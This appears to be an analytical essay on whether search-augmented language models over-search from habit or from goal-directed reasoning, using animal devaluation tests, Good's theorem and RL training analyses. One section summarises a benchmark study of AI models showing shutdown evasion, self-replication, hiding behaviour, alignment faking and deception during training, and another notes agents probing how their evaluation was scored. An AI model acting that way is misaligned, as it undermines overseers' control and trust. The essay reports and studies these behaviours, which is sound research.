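# Do Language Models Search From Habit or to Serve a Goal?

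## What counts as habitual search and what counts as goal-directed search

Many language models can answer questions using a search tool as well as what they absorbed in training. These models often over-search, which means they search when they could answer as well without it, or when the search cannot improve the answer, for example after the results have stopped helping. One explanation is that the model searches because information serves its goal of giving a good answer. Another is that searching is a habit, a response to questions that the model learned in training and now repeats regardless of what the search would contribute. Telling a model that searches are expensive should make it search less if the first explanation is right, but will do little if searching is a habit, in which case its developers will have to retrain it.

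*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the behaviour with a question about who will be president of the United States in 2075. A model without a search tool replies that no one knows, which is the best answer available. A model with one reasons about what it must find out first and begins to search, though no website holds the answer. In a milder case from *DSPO* (2025), a model trained to search looks up the location of Cornell University, reads a page on the university's history, and concludes that Cornell is "indeed" in Ithaca. The "indeed" suggests that the model was checking an answer it already had, but the example doesn't test what it would have answered without the tool.

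*Demystifying and Enhancing the Efficiency of Large Language Model Based Search Agents* (2025) gives an example of a question that needs a search, which asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume named Curious. The model first reasons that it has to identify the singer. It then writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run an outside program, such as a web search, and receive the result as text. The result links the perfume to Britney Spears. The surrounding software appends this text to everything the model has written so far and feeds it all back to the model. The model reasons again, searches again, and answers McComb, Mississippi.

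A tool call is text written by the same network that writes the reasoning and the answer. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) formalises each step as a choice between two separate sets of actions, generating words and calling a tool. The model makes this choice before the first search and again after every result. The dispute is over whether habit or a goal determines these choices.

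### What a search is worth

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, worked out in 1966 what a decision-maker should pay for information before acting. The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from deciding after seeing the information instead of before:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, x]\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

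Here $a$ ranges over the answers the agent could give, $x$ ranges over the results the search could return, and $U$ is the value of the outcome. In the first term the agent picks its answer after reading the result, and in the second it picks without searching. The UBC Wiki's course notes describe the quantity as the most one would pay a fortune teller to reveal the result of a match before betting on it. A search engine returns imperfect information, so the value of a search depends on how much it raises the chance of being right.

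Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and each search deducts 0.05. On one question, the model has a 0.90 chance of being right without searching and a 0.94 chance after a search, so searching lowers its expected score by 0.01. On another question, a search raises the chance from 0.50 to 0.80, for a net gain of 0.25. With any deduction between 0.04 and 0.30, an agent that weighs the expected benefit of information against the deduction will search only on the second question.

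Stakes enter the same way. If a right answer is worth $V$, a search that lifts the chance of being right from $p_0$ to $p_1$ at a price $c$ pays when

$$V\,(p_1 - p_0) > c$$

The search on the easy question is therefore justified only when a right answer is worth more than 1.25. If the search adds nothing, so that $p_1 = p_0$, it is not justified however much a right answer is worth.

If searching is free, both searches are worthwhile, including the one that raises 0.90 to 0.94. An agent that then searches on the easy question is following the formula. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected outcome for an ideal reasoner. A count of unneeded searches, however high, is therefore not evidence of habit by itself when searching is free.

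This limits what we can conclude from existing measurements. Xie and colleagues took the questions their models had answered correctly, cut each chain of searches short at every possible point, and forced an answer there to find the fewest searches that still produced a correct one. The models ran 70.5% more searches than that minimum. But the minimum can be identified only afterwards. When a model finds the right answer on its second search, it has not yet confirmed that answer, so a third search to check it may be worthwhile.

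Xie and colleagues' cost measure counts each search as 500 output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At the prices they cite, 0.60 dollars per million output tokens and 5 dollars per thousand searches, one search costs as much as more than 8,000 output tokens, so the measure understates the cost of searching. More importantly, the researchers apply this cost when they score the results, so it reflects the expense to whoever runs the model and does not itself penalize the model for searching.

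Their accuracy figures give a rough estimate of how much search helped. The test set had 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Averaged over nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. Over the whole set, this is a net gain of about three percentage points. A model that could not tell the two kinds of question apart would therefore do slightly better by always searching if searches carried no penalty. If each question took one search with a penalty of 0.05, it would do better never to search. On this reading, the search for the president of 2075 is a by-product of a policy that raises accuracy on average. But this explanation fits that question poorly, because the model in the illustration could tell at once, without searching, that nobody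 knows the answer.

### The lever-press experiments

Animal psychologists faced the same problem first. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects food and wants it, or because past rewards have made pressing a habit, and an observer cannot tell which just by watching it press.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated habitual from goal-directed behavior by changing how much rats wanted a food. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind regardless of pressing. They then taught one group an aversion to the food earned by pressing and the other group an aversion to the free food. (The usual method is to make the animal ill with a toxin in connection with the food.) When they gave the rats the lever again, now with no food delivered, the rats with an aversion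 to the earned food pressed less than the other group.

The second food makes this result convincing. Both groups had acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite or a dislike of the apparatus cannot explain the difference. The groups differed only in whether the disliked food was the one that pressing used to produce. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) explains that if the animals pressed the lever because they knew it produced the pellet, an aversion to the pellet should reduce pressing more than an aversion to the other food, and it did. In this test, called outcome devaluation, researchers make an outcome worthless and see whether the action that used to produce it continues.

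In 1985, Dickinson distinguished "actions", which are goal-directed, from "habits". Bouton's *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021) gives the current version of the distinction. An animal performs a goal-directed action because it remembers the goal and values it, whereas a cue triggers a habit automatically, without the goal in mind. A rat with a habit of pressing a lever for pellets keeps pressing even when it would refuse to eat them. Long training makes habits more likely, and *Predictive representations* (2024) lists moderate training and complex tasks among the conditions under which behaviour stays goal-directed.

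Repetition alone does not make a habit. In experiments that Bouton reviews, rats learned that pressing could produce food during a 30-second tone. They were still goal-directed on the devaluation test after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 pairings of press and pellet, whereas procedures without such a signal can produce a habit after about 360 pairings. In the tone experiments, habit formation depended on how predictable the food was. A habit formed when every tone brought at least one pellet, but when only half of the tones did, the behaviour remained sensitive to the value of the food. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop attending to what they do once its reward is certain.

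The other classic test, contingency degradation, leaves the food as attractive as before but breaks the link between pressing the lever and getting food, then tests whether the animal keeps pressing. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual procedure, in which the experimenter starts giving the reward whether or not the animal presses. An animal that keeps track of what its pressing achieves will press less, because pressing no longer achieves anything. In a simulation in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), an artificial agent reduced its responses quickly if the link was broken early in training, and more slowly the longer it had been rewarded before the break.

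The devaluation test depends on the lever delivering nothing. If the rat pressed and received a pellet that now disgusted it, the pellet would punish pressing, and punishment can suppress habitual as well as goal-directed pressing. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* demonstrates this directly. In that study, rats went on pressing in the unrewarded test as if their food were still good, but when the lever began to deliver the food again, the saline-treated rats among them pressed less. They had learned something new, so the drop doesn't show why they pressed before. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* still uses an unrewarded test, in which each mouse drinks its fill of either the flavour it used to earn or a different one, and then presses a lever that delivers nothing. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavour.

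### Carrying the tests over to models

Search is goal-directed when the model searches because it represents what the information would contribute to its goal, and when its searching changes as that contribution changes. Search is habitual when the situation triggers it because training reinforced it or the model copied it, regardless of what the information would contribute now.

Engineers make a similar distinction between model-free and model-based control. Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, match habit with model-free control, in which an agent acts on stored estimates of how much reward its actions have brought, and goal-directed behaviour with model-based control, in which it plans with a model of its environment. The reinforcement learning that shapes language models is usually model-free, but that term describes how training adjusted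 the weights, the numbers that fix the network's behaviour. A network trained this way may still plan when it reads a question, and only tests on the finished network can show whether it does.

For a language model, the equivalent of the lever that delivers nothing is to change the prompt while keeping the weights fixed. The experimenter writes that each search loses five points, or that nobody will use the answer, and checks whether the model still searches. Because the weights are fixed, the stated change cannot have reinforced or punished searching. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses a design that would suit this test, although its tasks are ones such as essays and translations. Each model receives two prompts that are identical except for the stated consequence of success. Judges who cannot see that consequence compare the two pieces of work, so any systematic difference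 must come from the consequence.

Retraining a model to make fewer tool calls is like giving an animal the disgusting pellet each time it responds, because both can teach a new habit. Zeng and colleagues trained models with a reward that depended on tool calls as well as correctness. Unnecessary calls fell by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy. This is a successful engineering result, but it doesn't show whether the models search from habit or to serve a goal. Calls would fall whether a model had learned to weigh the penalty for each call or had acquired a new habit of calling less.

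A long session can make the two procedures hard to tell apart. If the software deducts points after every search and prints the balance, the model may pick up a pattern from the text in its context, even though its weights don't change. The clearest observation is therefore the model's first decision after the prompt states the change.

The animal experiments suggest two further precautions. The first is to include a control, because a prompt that mentions a penalty for searching might make a model terser in general, much as illness might put a rat off all food. The equivalent of the second food would be a prompt that puts the same penalty on a different tool, such as a calculator. Goal-directed search should fall when the penalty is on searching and hold steady when it is on the calculator. The second precaution is to check that the devaluation worked. In the amphetamine study, the rats'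 pressing could be called a habit because the same animals visited the food tray less, which showed that they disliked the food. A model that keeps searching despite a stated penalty of five points may have a habit, or it may have failed to connect the penalty with its own searches. Asking it how many points a search loses helps a little, but better evidence would be another choice in the same session that does respond to the penalty.

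Contingency degradation can be applied to language models in two ways. The strict version puts the relevant documents in the prompt from the start, so the model has the information whether or not it searches. In a looser version, used in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), the search tool keeps returning text, but the text no longer helps. In that case, even a purely goal-directed searcher should not stop after the first bad result, since a reworded query may succeed or the source may recover, but it should become more likely to stop as useless results accumulate.

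### Goals pursued on false beliefs

Goal-directed search can still be poor search, because an agent acts on its own estimate of the value of information, and that estimate can be wrong. For example, a model might answer a question correctly 90% of the time unaided and 94% of the time with a search, but estimate these figures at 50% and 80%. At a price of 0.05, it will search, even though the search adds only 0.04. If the price rises to 0.40, it will stop searching, because the price now exceeds the 0.30 it expects to gain. The model misjudges its stored knowledge, meaning what it can answer from its weights without a tool, but its choice still depends on how much it estimates the search is worth.

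Zeng and colleagues argue that errors of this kind are common. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B, one of the models they tested, averaged 2.2 tool calls per problem even where it was right more than 80% of the time without tools. Across models, the number of calls stayed roughly level as accuracy without tools rose. They conclude that models misjudge what they know. That would explain the steady number of calls, but so would a habit of calling the tool on every problem. Distinguishing the two explanations requires changing something other than the difficulty of the problem.

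The table sets out what should happen to the amount of searching after such a change, with the weights fixed throughout.

| Change | Goal-directed, judges its own knowledge correctly | Goal-directed, underrates its own knowledge | Habitual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search costs more | Falls, first where searching adds least | Falls, but lasts longer on questions it wrongly thinks it cannot answer | Stays the same |
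| A right answer is worth more, and searches have a price | Rises where searching helps a little | Rises, also where searching does not help | Stays the same |
| Searching cannot help (broken tool, or the documents are already in the prompt) | Stops once this is evident | Stops once this is evident | Continues |
| Only the wording or layout of the prompt changes | Stays the same | Stays the same, unless the wording alters its confidence | May rise or fall |

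The last row comes from Bouton's finding that habits depend on context more than goal-directed actions do. For example, a rat's habit weakens when the rat is moved to a different box. For a model, the equivalent of the box is the prompt scaffold, the fixed text around a user's request that holds role instructions, tool descriptions and format templates. If a new template changes how often the model searches while the price, the stakes and the usefulness of the results stay the same, the model's searching depends on something other than the value of information.

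Real models may give mixed results. Some theories of human behaviour would predict this, because they propose two control systems and an arbiter that shifts influence between them. A harder problem is that the table's last column assumes a habit does not respond to limits or penalties on searching. The rats in the 1981 experiments had no practice at having their food spoiled, but a language model may well have seen thousands of training prompts that mention budgets and limits, and reward may have taught it to search less whenever such words appear. That would also be a habit, triggered partly by the mention of a limit, and with a familiar phrase like "use at most three searches" it would look the same as a calculation. A better test would use an unfamiliar limit or penalty, such as one the model has to work out from two facts in different parts of the prompt, because that would not trigger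 a habit tied to the usual phrases.

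## The case that models search because information serves their goal

On this view, a language model searches because the result might improve its next decision, which is also why a doctor orders a blood test. The model need not value information for its own sake. The argument comes from decision theory and older writing on advanced AI, neither of which was about search tools, so applying it to search tools takes some work.

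### Why free information cannot hurt

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Someone betting on a horse might know only that the champion jockey will ride it, or might know much more. On the theory of probability Ayer was criticising, both resulting probabilities are correct relative to their evidence, so it is unclear why the second is better to bet on. I. J. Good answered Ayer in 1967 by proving that the better-informed bet has an expected value at least as high. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and an independent proof by Leonard Savage in 1954.

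The theorem is about an agent that assigns probabilities to hypotheses $H_i$ and chooses the act with the highest expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Before choosing, the agent can make a free observation with possible results $E_k$. Write $u_{ij}$ for the value of act $j$ if $H_i$ is true, and let

$$f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

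This is what act $j$ contributes to expected utility through the cases where the result is $E_k$. An agent that does not look has to pick one act for all the results. An agent that looks can pick a different act for each. Good's theorem is the inequality

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

An agent that looks can expect to do at least as well as one that does not, because it can always ignore what it learns. If it does what it would have done without looking, it does just as well, and it will act differently only when it expects to gain.

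Suppose a model has to say whether diplomats signed a treaty in Vienna or Geneva, and it gives Vienna a probability of 70%. If it answers at once, it says Vienna and has a 70% chance of being right. If it searches first, it gets a page that names the right city 80% of the time. The page has a 56% chance of correctly naming Vienna and a 24% chance of correctly naming Geneva, so the model raises its chance of being right to 80% by following the page.

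If the model instead starts out 90% sure of Vienna, a page naming Geneva is more likely to be wrong than right (0.18 against 0.08), so the model would still say Vienna. Its chance of being right is 0.90 with or without the search, so the search is worth nothing. With two possible answers, such a page helps only if its reliability is higher than the model's initial confidence.

### Information as a convergent goal

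Good's theorem covers what a rational agent should do when offered a free observation. The claim that AI systems will seek out information came later. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One was a drive to acquire resources. He first described these resources as physical, and the transcript of his conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), lists space, time, free energy and matter. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explicitly includes information. Its main example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot would want money for chess books and tutors, and systems in general would be motivated to get information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better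 sensors.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. He thought the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests a psychological tug. People file their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, a model with a standing pull towards information would be closer to a habitual searcher than to a goal-directed one. For Bostrom's agent, information that will never affect a decision has no value. He also mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain because it has less to work out.

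Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes the thesis so that it can be proved. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, with points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens, and a finite set of outcomes at the ends. Each strategy yields a probability distribution over the outcomes, which he calls a lottery. In his simplest sense of power, one position gives the agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more.

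Tarsney's agent maximises expected utility, expects to go on doing so, and is certain that its goals will not change. Because we don't know those goals, he draws the agent's utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance and rules out no pattern of utilities except, almost surely, indifference between all outcomes. He then proves that the agent, choosing between two positions, is more likely to take the one that offers strictly more lotteries. The agent never does worse by taking that position, and it does better under some of the goals it might have.

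Gaining information is a special case of this. An agent that waits for a result has the same actions available afterward as it had before. It can still commit to one action whatever the result, and averaged over the results, this gives the same lottery as taking that action without the information. So the agent keeps every lottery it had, and it may gain new ones, such as the lottery from taking one action after one result and a different action after another. Good's theorem relies on the same step, but here the step does not depend on what the agent wants.

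That is useful for thinking about language models because nobody knows exactly what goal, if any, training has given them. One model's goal might be to give the true answer, another's to give whatever answer a grader will accept, and a third's to satisfy the user. All three would usually do better if they had more information before answering.

This result is weaker than it may seem, because Tarsney's agent is indifferent when information adds nothing of value and chooses at random whether to search. An agent that was certain no website could help it name the president in 2075 would therefore search about half the time. A model that always searches on such questions either has some other reason to search or thinks there is some chance the search will help. If searching has no drawbacks, even a very small chance is enough to make the model search every time.

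### When calls are free

Suppose developers train a model with outcome-only reward, which scores only the final answer and ignores the number of tool calls, and the model learns the goal of getting answers right. This goal gives the model no reason to avoid searching. The model has reason to run a search even if the chance that it will improve the answer is one in a thousand. At those odds, whoever pays for the searches will pay for roughly 999 wasted ones for each that helps.

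The same reasoning explains why such a model might not stop once it has an answer. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, then check again. Each check adds a little less certainty than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

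Suppose a model's first answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and each further search halves the remaining risk. The first search raises the chance of a right answer by 5 percentage points, the second by 2.5, the third by 1.25 and the fourth by about 0.6. If a right answer scores 1 and each search deducts 0.01, the model should stop after the third search. If each search deducts 0.001, it should stop after the sixth. With no deduction, it has no reason to stop until the software cuts it off.

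The model and the person paying for it may then agree on all the facts and still have different objectives. Let $V$ be the value of a right answer, $p$ the chance of getting one, $n$ the number of searches and $c$ the price of each. The payer wants to maximise $Vp - cn$, while the model maximises $Vp$. Searches that look excessive to the payer are correct given the model's objective.

This makes price a harder test to interpret. A model told that each search costs its operator half a cent may keep searching and still be goal-directed, if saving the operator money is not part of its goal. Deducting points from the model's own score is a better test, since a model whose goal is a high score has reason to avoid the deduction. But this assumes the model has that goal, which outcome-only reward does not guarantee. Training may have rewarded right answers without giving the model any goal that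 a stated score would affect.

Omohundro also describes a drive to use resources efficiently, which would limit searching. His systems divide each resource among its uses so that a little more of it would do equal good in any of them. A model that treated time, or the limited amount of text it can process at once, as a resource would ration its searches even without a penalty for searching. If his account applies to language models, heavy over-searching suggests that they do not treat what searches use up as a resource of their own.

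Some evidence suggests that AI agents seek information for purposes nobody gave them. In an August 2026 investigation, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that agents in an incident that July had acted mainly to understand how their evaluation was scored. This fits the goal-directed view well, but one unusual incident is weak evidence about why models search when given ordinary factual questions.

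### Where the guarantee fails

Good's theorem is about expected gains, so a model that overrates its sources can become less accurate by searching. In the treaty example, suppose the model is 70% sure of Vienna and believes that the page is right 80% of the time, but the page is right only 60% of the time. If the model searches and follows the page, it expects its chance of being right to rise to 80%, but the chance falls to 60%, assuming its original 70% was accurate. Something like this may explain why Xie and colleagues found that models with a search tool were less likely to decline unanswerable questions, since search results can make a bad answer look supported.

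Good also assumed that learning something leaves the value of each act unchanged. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021) gives cases where this and other hidden assumptions fail, so that even a flawless reasoner should refuse free information. In one, you choose between a crime novel and a biography. You would enjoy the novel more, but only if you don't know who the villain is, so you should refuse a free plot summary. One could reply that the summary isn't really free, because it spoils the novel. Either way, a similar problem arises when a user asks a model for an unaided guess, because a looked-up answer is not what the user wanted.

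Another counterexample is closer to how search tools are ordinarily used. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would pick without any evidence and put a dollar in that box. Someone offers you a note that names the box with the dollar, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. You can expect to get the dollar if you refuse the note, but if you read it, you will follow it, and your expected winnings drop to 90 cents. (This assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they cause.) Your unaided choice was more reliable than the note, but you could not use it once you had read the note. A language model could be in a similar position if its first answer is usually right but it defers to whatever page it has just read.

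The theorem also assumes that the agent has precise probabilities. An agent with imprecise beliefs might put the chance of rain somewhere between 30% and 60%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not extend to such agents under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. It is unclear whether a language model has a single precise probability for each answer.

For search tools, the assumption that information is free is probably the one most often false. Tarsney accepts that information is almost never free, and he compares Good's theorem to results about infinitely repeated games, which are informative although nobody plays such games. But his proof fails if each search deducts even a small amount from the score. With a deduction of 0.05, a model that searches can no longer give its unaided answer at full score. Neither searching nor answering directly then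 offers everything the other does, so the result about larger sets of lotteries does not apply.

He also proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. For instance, an agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes poor wants a better chance at the few good ones. So when searching has drawbacks, we cannot predict from the convergence argument alone whether a model will search.

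Tarsney also qualifies which systems his argument covers. He says that treating an agent as maximising expected utility is a substantive assumption, and he doubts the common argument that enough optimisation will produce such agents. He adds that language models are not particularly agentic on their own, though they can be part of larger systems that are.

My main worry about the free-call argument would remain even if all these assumptions held.

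When searching carries no penalty, a model that searches whenever it meets a question benefits as much as one that works out the value of each search, provided both use the results well. The two can differ only where a search is worthless, and even there the second model might search, because doing so does not lower its reward. A reward based only on outcomes would give both models the same score, so it would not favor working out the value of a search.

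### Instrumental behaviour during training

The convergence argument also suggests, more broadly, that training a model hard towards an objective should bring out behaviour that helps with many objectives. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this effect in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example by running its code against tests.

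The researchers gave the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of the model, saved at successive points in its training. The tasks test for six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one task, the model is helping to organise a climate conference and has to explain how it would handle influential sceptics who plan to attend. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted responses scoring at least 0.5 as instrumental.

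| Point in training | Instrumental responses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference training (learning from preferred and rejected answers) | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

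The rate rose through preference training and early reinforcement learning, then fell to less than half its starting level. Between the first version and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing an instrumental response and 3 started. The paper's abstract and main text report slightly different p-values for this decline, but all are below 0.05. The researchers tested only the first and last versions of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

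Alparslan and colleagues caution that they studied one model family on one small benchmark, and that the absolute rates depend on the judge. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's responses but on only 55% of those at step 200, so the peak is the least certain part of the curve. They also capped responses at 1,024 tokens. If reinforcement learning made the model reason longer, more of the later responses may have been cut off before the model reached a plan, which could explain some of the decline.

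None of the six behaviours is information-seeking, and the benchmark scores what the model writes about a scenario, not what it does with a tool. The researchers suggest that a reward for correct mathematics or code gives a model little incentive to preserve itself or deceive anyone, but searching can directly raise the reward on a factual question. A fall in talk of evading shutdown is therefore no reason to expect a fall in searching. The result is in some tension with Omohundro's idea that drives are present unless explicitly counteracted, since nothing in a checker for mathematics or code targets the six behaviours. However, Omohundro was writing about much more advanced systems than a 7-billion-parameter model.

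## The case that search is a habit formed by reward and imitation

A model can search from habit without representing what the search would contribute. Training only has to make the words that start a search more likely when a question appears. Reinforcement learning can do this by rewarding attempts that end in a correct answer, since these attempts often include a search. Imitation training can do it by teaching the model to reproduce the recorded behaviour of people or other models, including their searches.

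### How reward favours searching

Developers often train search models with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same question several times, a program scores each attempt, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

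Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It searches in four attempts and gets all four right. It answers directly in the other four and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The advantage averages +0.58 for the attempts with a search and −0.58 for those without, so the model becomes more likely to search.

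That is reasonable, since searching helped on this question. But suppose the next question is easy and the model gets all eight attempts right, again searching in four of them. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero, and nothing discourages the four needless searches. The same weights handle both questions, so the first could make the model more likely to search in general, and the second would do nothing to reverse this.

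The table gives the averages for these two groups and four others. In each group, four attempts include one search and four include none.

| Right with search | Right without search | Charge per search | Average advantage of searching | Average advantage of not searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | None | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | None | −0.38 | +0.38 |
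| 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.05 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.05 | +0.54 | −0.54 |
| 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.05 | −1 | +1 |

The third row shows a limit to the habit account. A reward for right answers discourages searching when misleading results make the answers worse, but it doesn't discourage useless searches that do no harm.

A penalty of 0.05 per search changes the advantages in the all-right group to −1 for searching and +1 for not searching. A penalty of 0.001 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards and only the penalty makes the rewards in this group differ. Where searching helps, the 0.05 penalty barely changes the advantages. A small penalty therefore pushes the model to search only where it helps, provided the network can tell the two kinds of question apart.

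GRPO with a reward for the final answer also treats every part of an attempt alike. If the model finds the answer with its first search, runs two more and then answers correctly, training reinforces all three queries. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) excludes retrieved text from training because the model didn't write it, but includes the queries because the model did. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers train models to seek information, points out that a reward for the final answer gives limited guidance about individual actions. Some newer methods therefore score each search separately.

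### What happens to tool calls during training

Zeng and colleagues tracked calls to a Python interpreter while training three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. The models first learned to imitate worked examples, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem on a competition for strong high-school students.

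More calls might mean that the model had learned to solve harder problems. To check this, the researchers estimated how many calls a problem could reasonably need. They sampled many solutions from each model before reinforcement learning and recorded the most calls it made in a correct solution. The trained models consistently exceeded this limit. The limit is imperfect because a model that has learned new methods may need more calls than its earlier version ever used, but the result still makes the extra calls harder to explain as necessary.

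The paper's introduction gives the growth during training as 65%, far less than a rise from 2.2 to 6.8. The figure seems to come from a different comparison in the same paper. On grade-school problems that the models could usually solve unaided, four models trained with reinforcement learning averaged 1.42 calls per problem, 65% more than the 0.86 averaged by six general open models. The four ranged from 0.21 to 3.09, so reinforcement learning does not lead to any particular level of tool use.

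*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a Wikipedia search tool. During training, the model earned reward only for right answers. Some early attempts included no search, but by step 50 nearly all included at least one. The share of redundant searches, made after the model had already found enough evidence, rose to about half.

They also used seven sets of factual questions to test three models trained this way. On questions that a model could answer from its stored knowledge, all three searched every time in all seven sets. Tang and colleagues tested a model from *Search-R1*, which also rewards only the final answer, and it searched on an average of 82.8% of such questions, ranging from 64.3% to 97.9% across the seven sets.

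The number of searches varied more than the decision to search. One of the three models averaged 2.26 searches on trivia questions and 3.86 on questions that require connecting facts from several articles. This suggests that the first search may be automatic, while later ones depend on the question or on what the model has found so far. If so, the same model could search from habit at one point in a session and to serve a goal at another.

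This growth could also come from a goal, because a model that aims at right answers has no reason to limit its searches when they carry no penalty. Zeng and colleagues call this "rational overuse". The habit account has the advantage of requiring less from training, which only has to teach the model to search whenever it gets a question.

### Rewarding the search itself

Some developers have rewarded searching directly. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained their model in two stages, the first of which was meant to teach it quickly how to call the search tool. In that stage, an attempt earned 0.5 for containing at least one search and 0.5 for following the required format, whether or not the answer was correct. A wrong answer with a search could therefore earn 1, twice the maximum for a right answer without one.

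This stage closely fits the definition of a habit, because it rewarded searching regardless of what the search contributed. Bouton's rats also formed habits under a similar condition, in which at least one pellet followed every tone. But the stage used only 350 questions and gave the same reward for one search as for several. It might explain why a model starts searching, but not why it keeps searching after finding the answer.

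In the second stage, Song and colleagues dropped this reward and instead rewarded the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Their choice of questions still favoured searching. They graded questions by how many attempts another model, equipped with search, needed to answer them correctly, and left out every question that took fewer than ten. All 8,148 questions in the second stage were of medium or high difficulty. The model probably saw few questions it could have answered just as well from stored knowledge, so it had little opportunity to learn when not to search.

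Jin and colleagues did not reward their model for searching. It received a reward of 1 if its answer exactly matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. They also deliberately avoided prompt instructions that would force it to search. The prompt allowed the model to search if it lacked some knowledge, but also to "search as many times as you want". The model still over-searched in the tests by Tang and colleagues, so over-searching does not require a direct reward for searching.

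### Learning to search by imitation

Imitation can produce needless searches even if every search in the training records was sensible. Suppose a person looks up the year of a treaty because they don't know it. The record contains the question, the query and the answer, but not the fact that the person didn't know the year. A model that learns to reproduce the record will learn to look up the year even if it already has the year in its weights and gains nothing from the search.

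The selection of records can make this worse, because people asked to demonstrate research will seldom answer from memory. Huang and colleagues note that demonstrations cover only the situations their collectors included, so a model trained on them may have no example of a question that needs no search. Imitation can also teach restraint, and the survey cites work that trains models on examples of when to retrieve and when not to. Preference training could encourage unnecessary searches too. If the people who compare answers favour those that look thoroughly researched, this training will reward extra searches whether or not they improved the answer.

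A third source of records is the model itself. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, developers have a model attempt many questions, then train it to reproduce its successful attempts. From the first group of eight attempts above, they would keep the six right answers, four of which include a search. The share of attempts with a search would rise from half in the original group to two thirds in the training data. For the all-right group, it would stay at half. Imitating successes therefore favours searching in the same way as GRPO, but it doesn't use the failed attempts.

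Tang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the two routes. All the models in the table started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Searches on questions it could answer unaided | Redundant searches | Average searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successful attempts | 52.5% | 14.8% | 1.56 |
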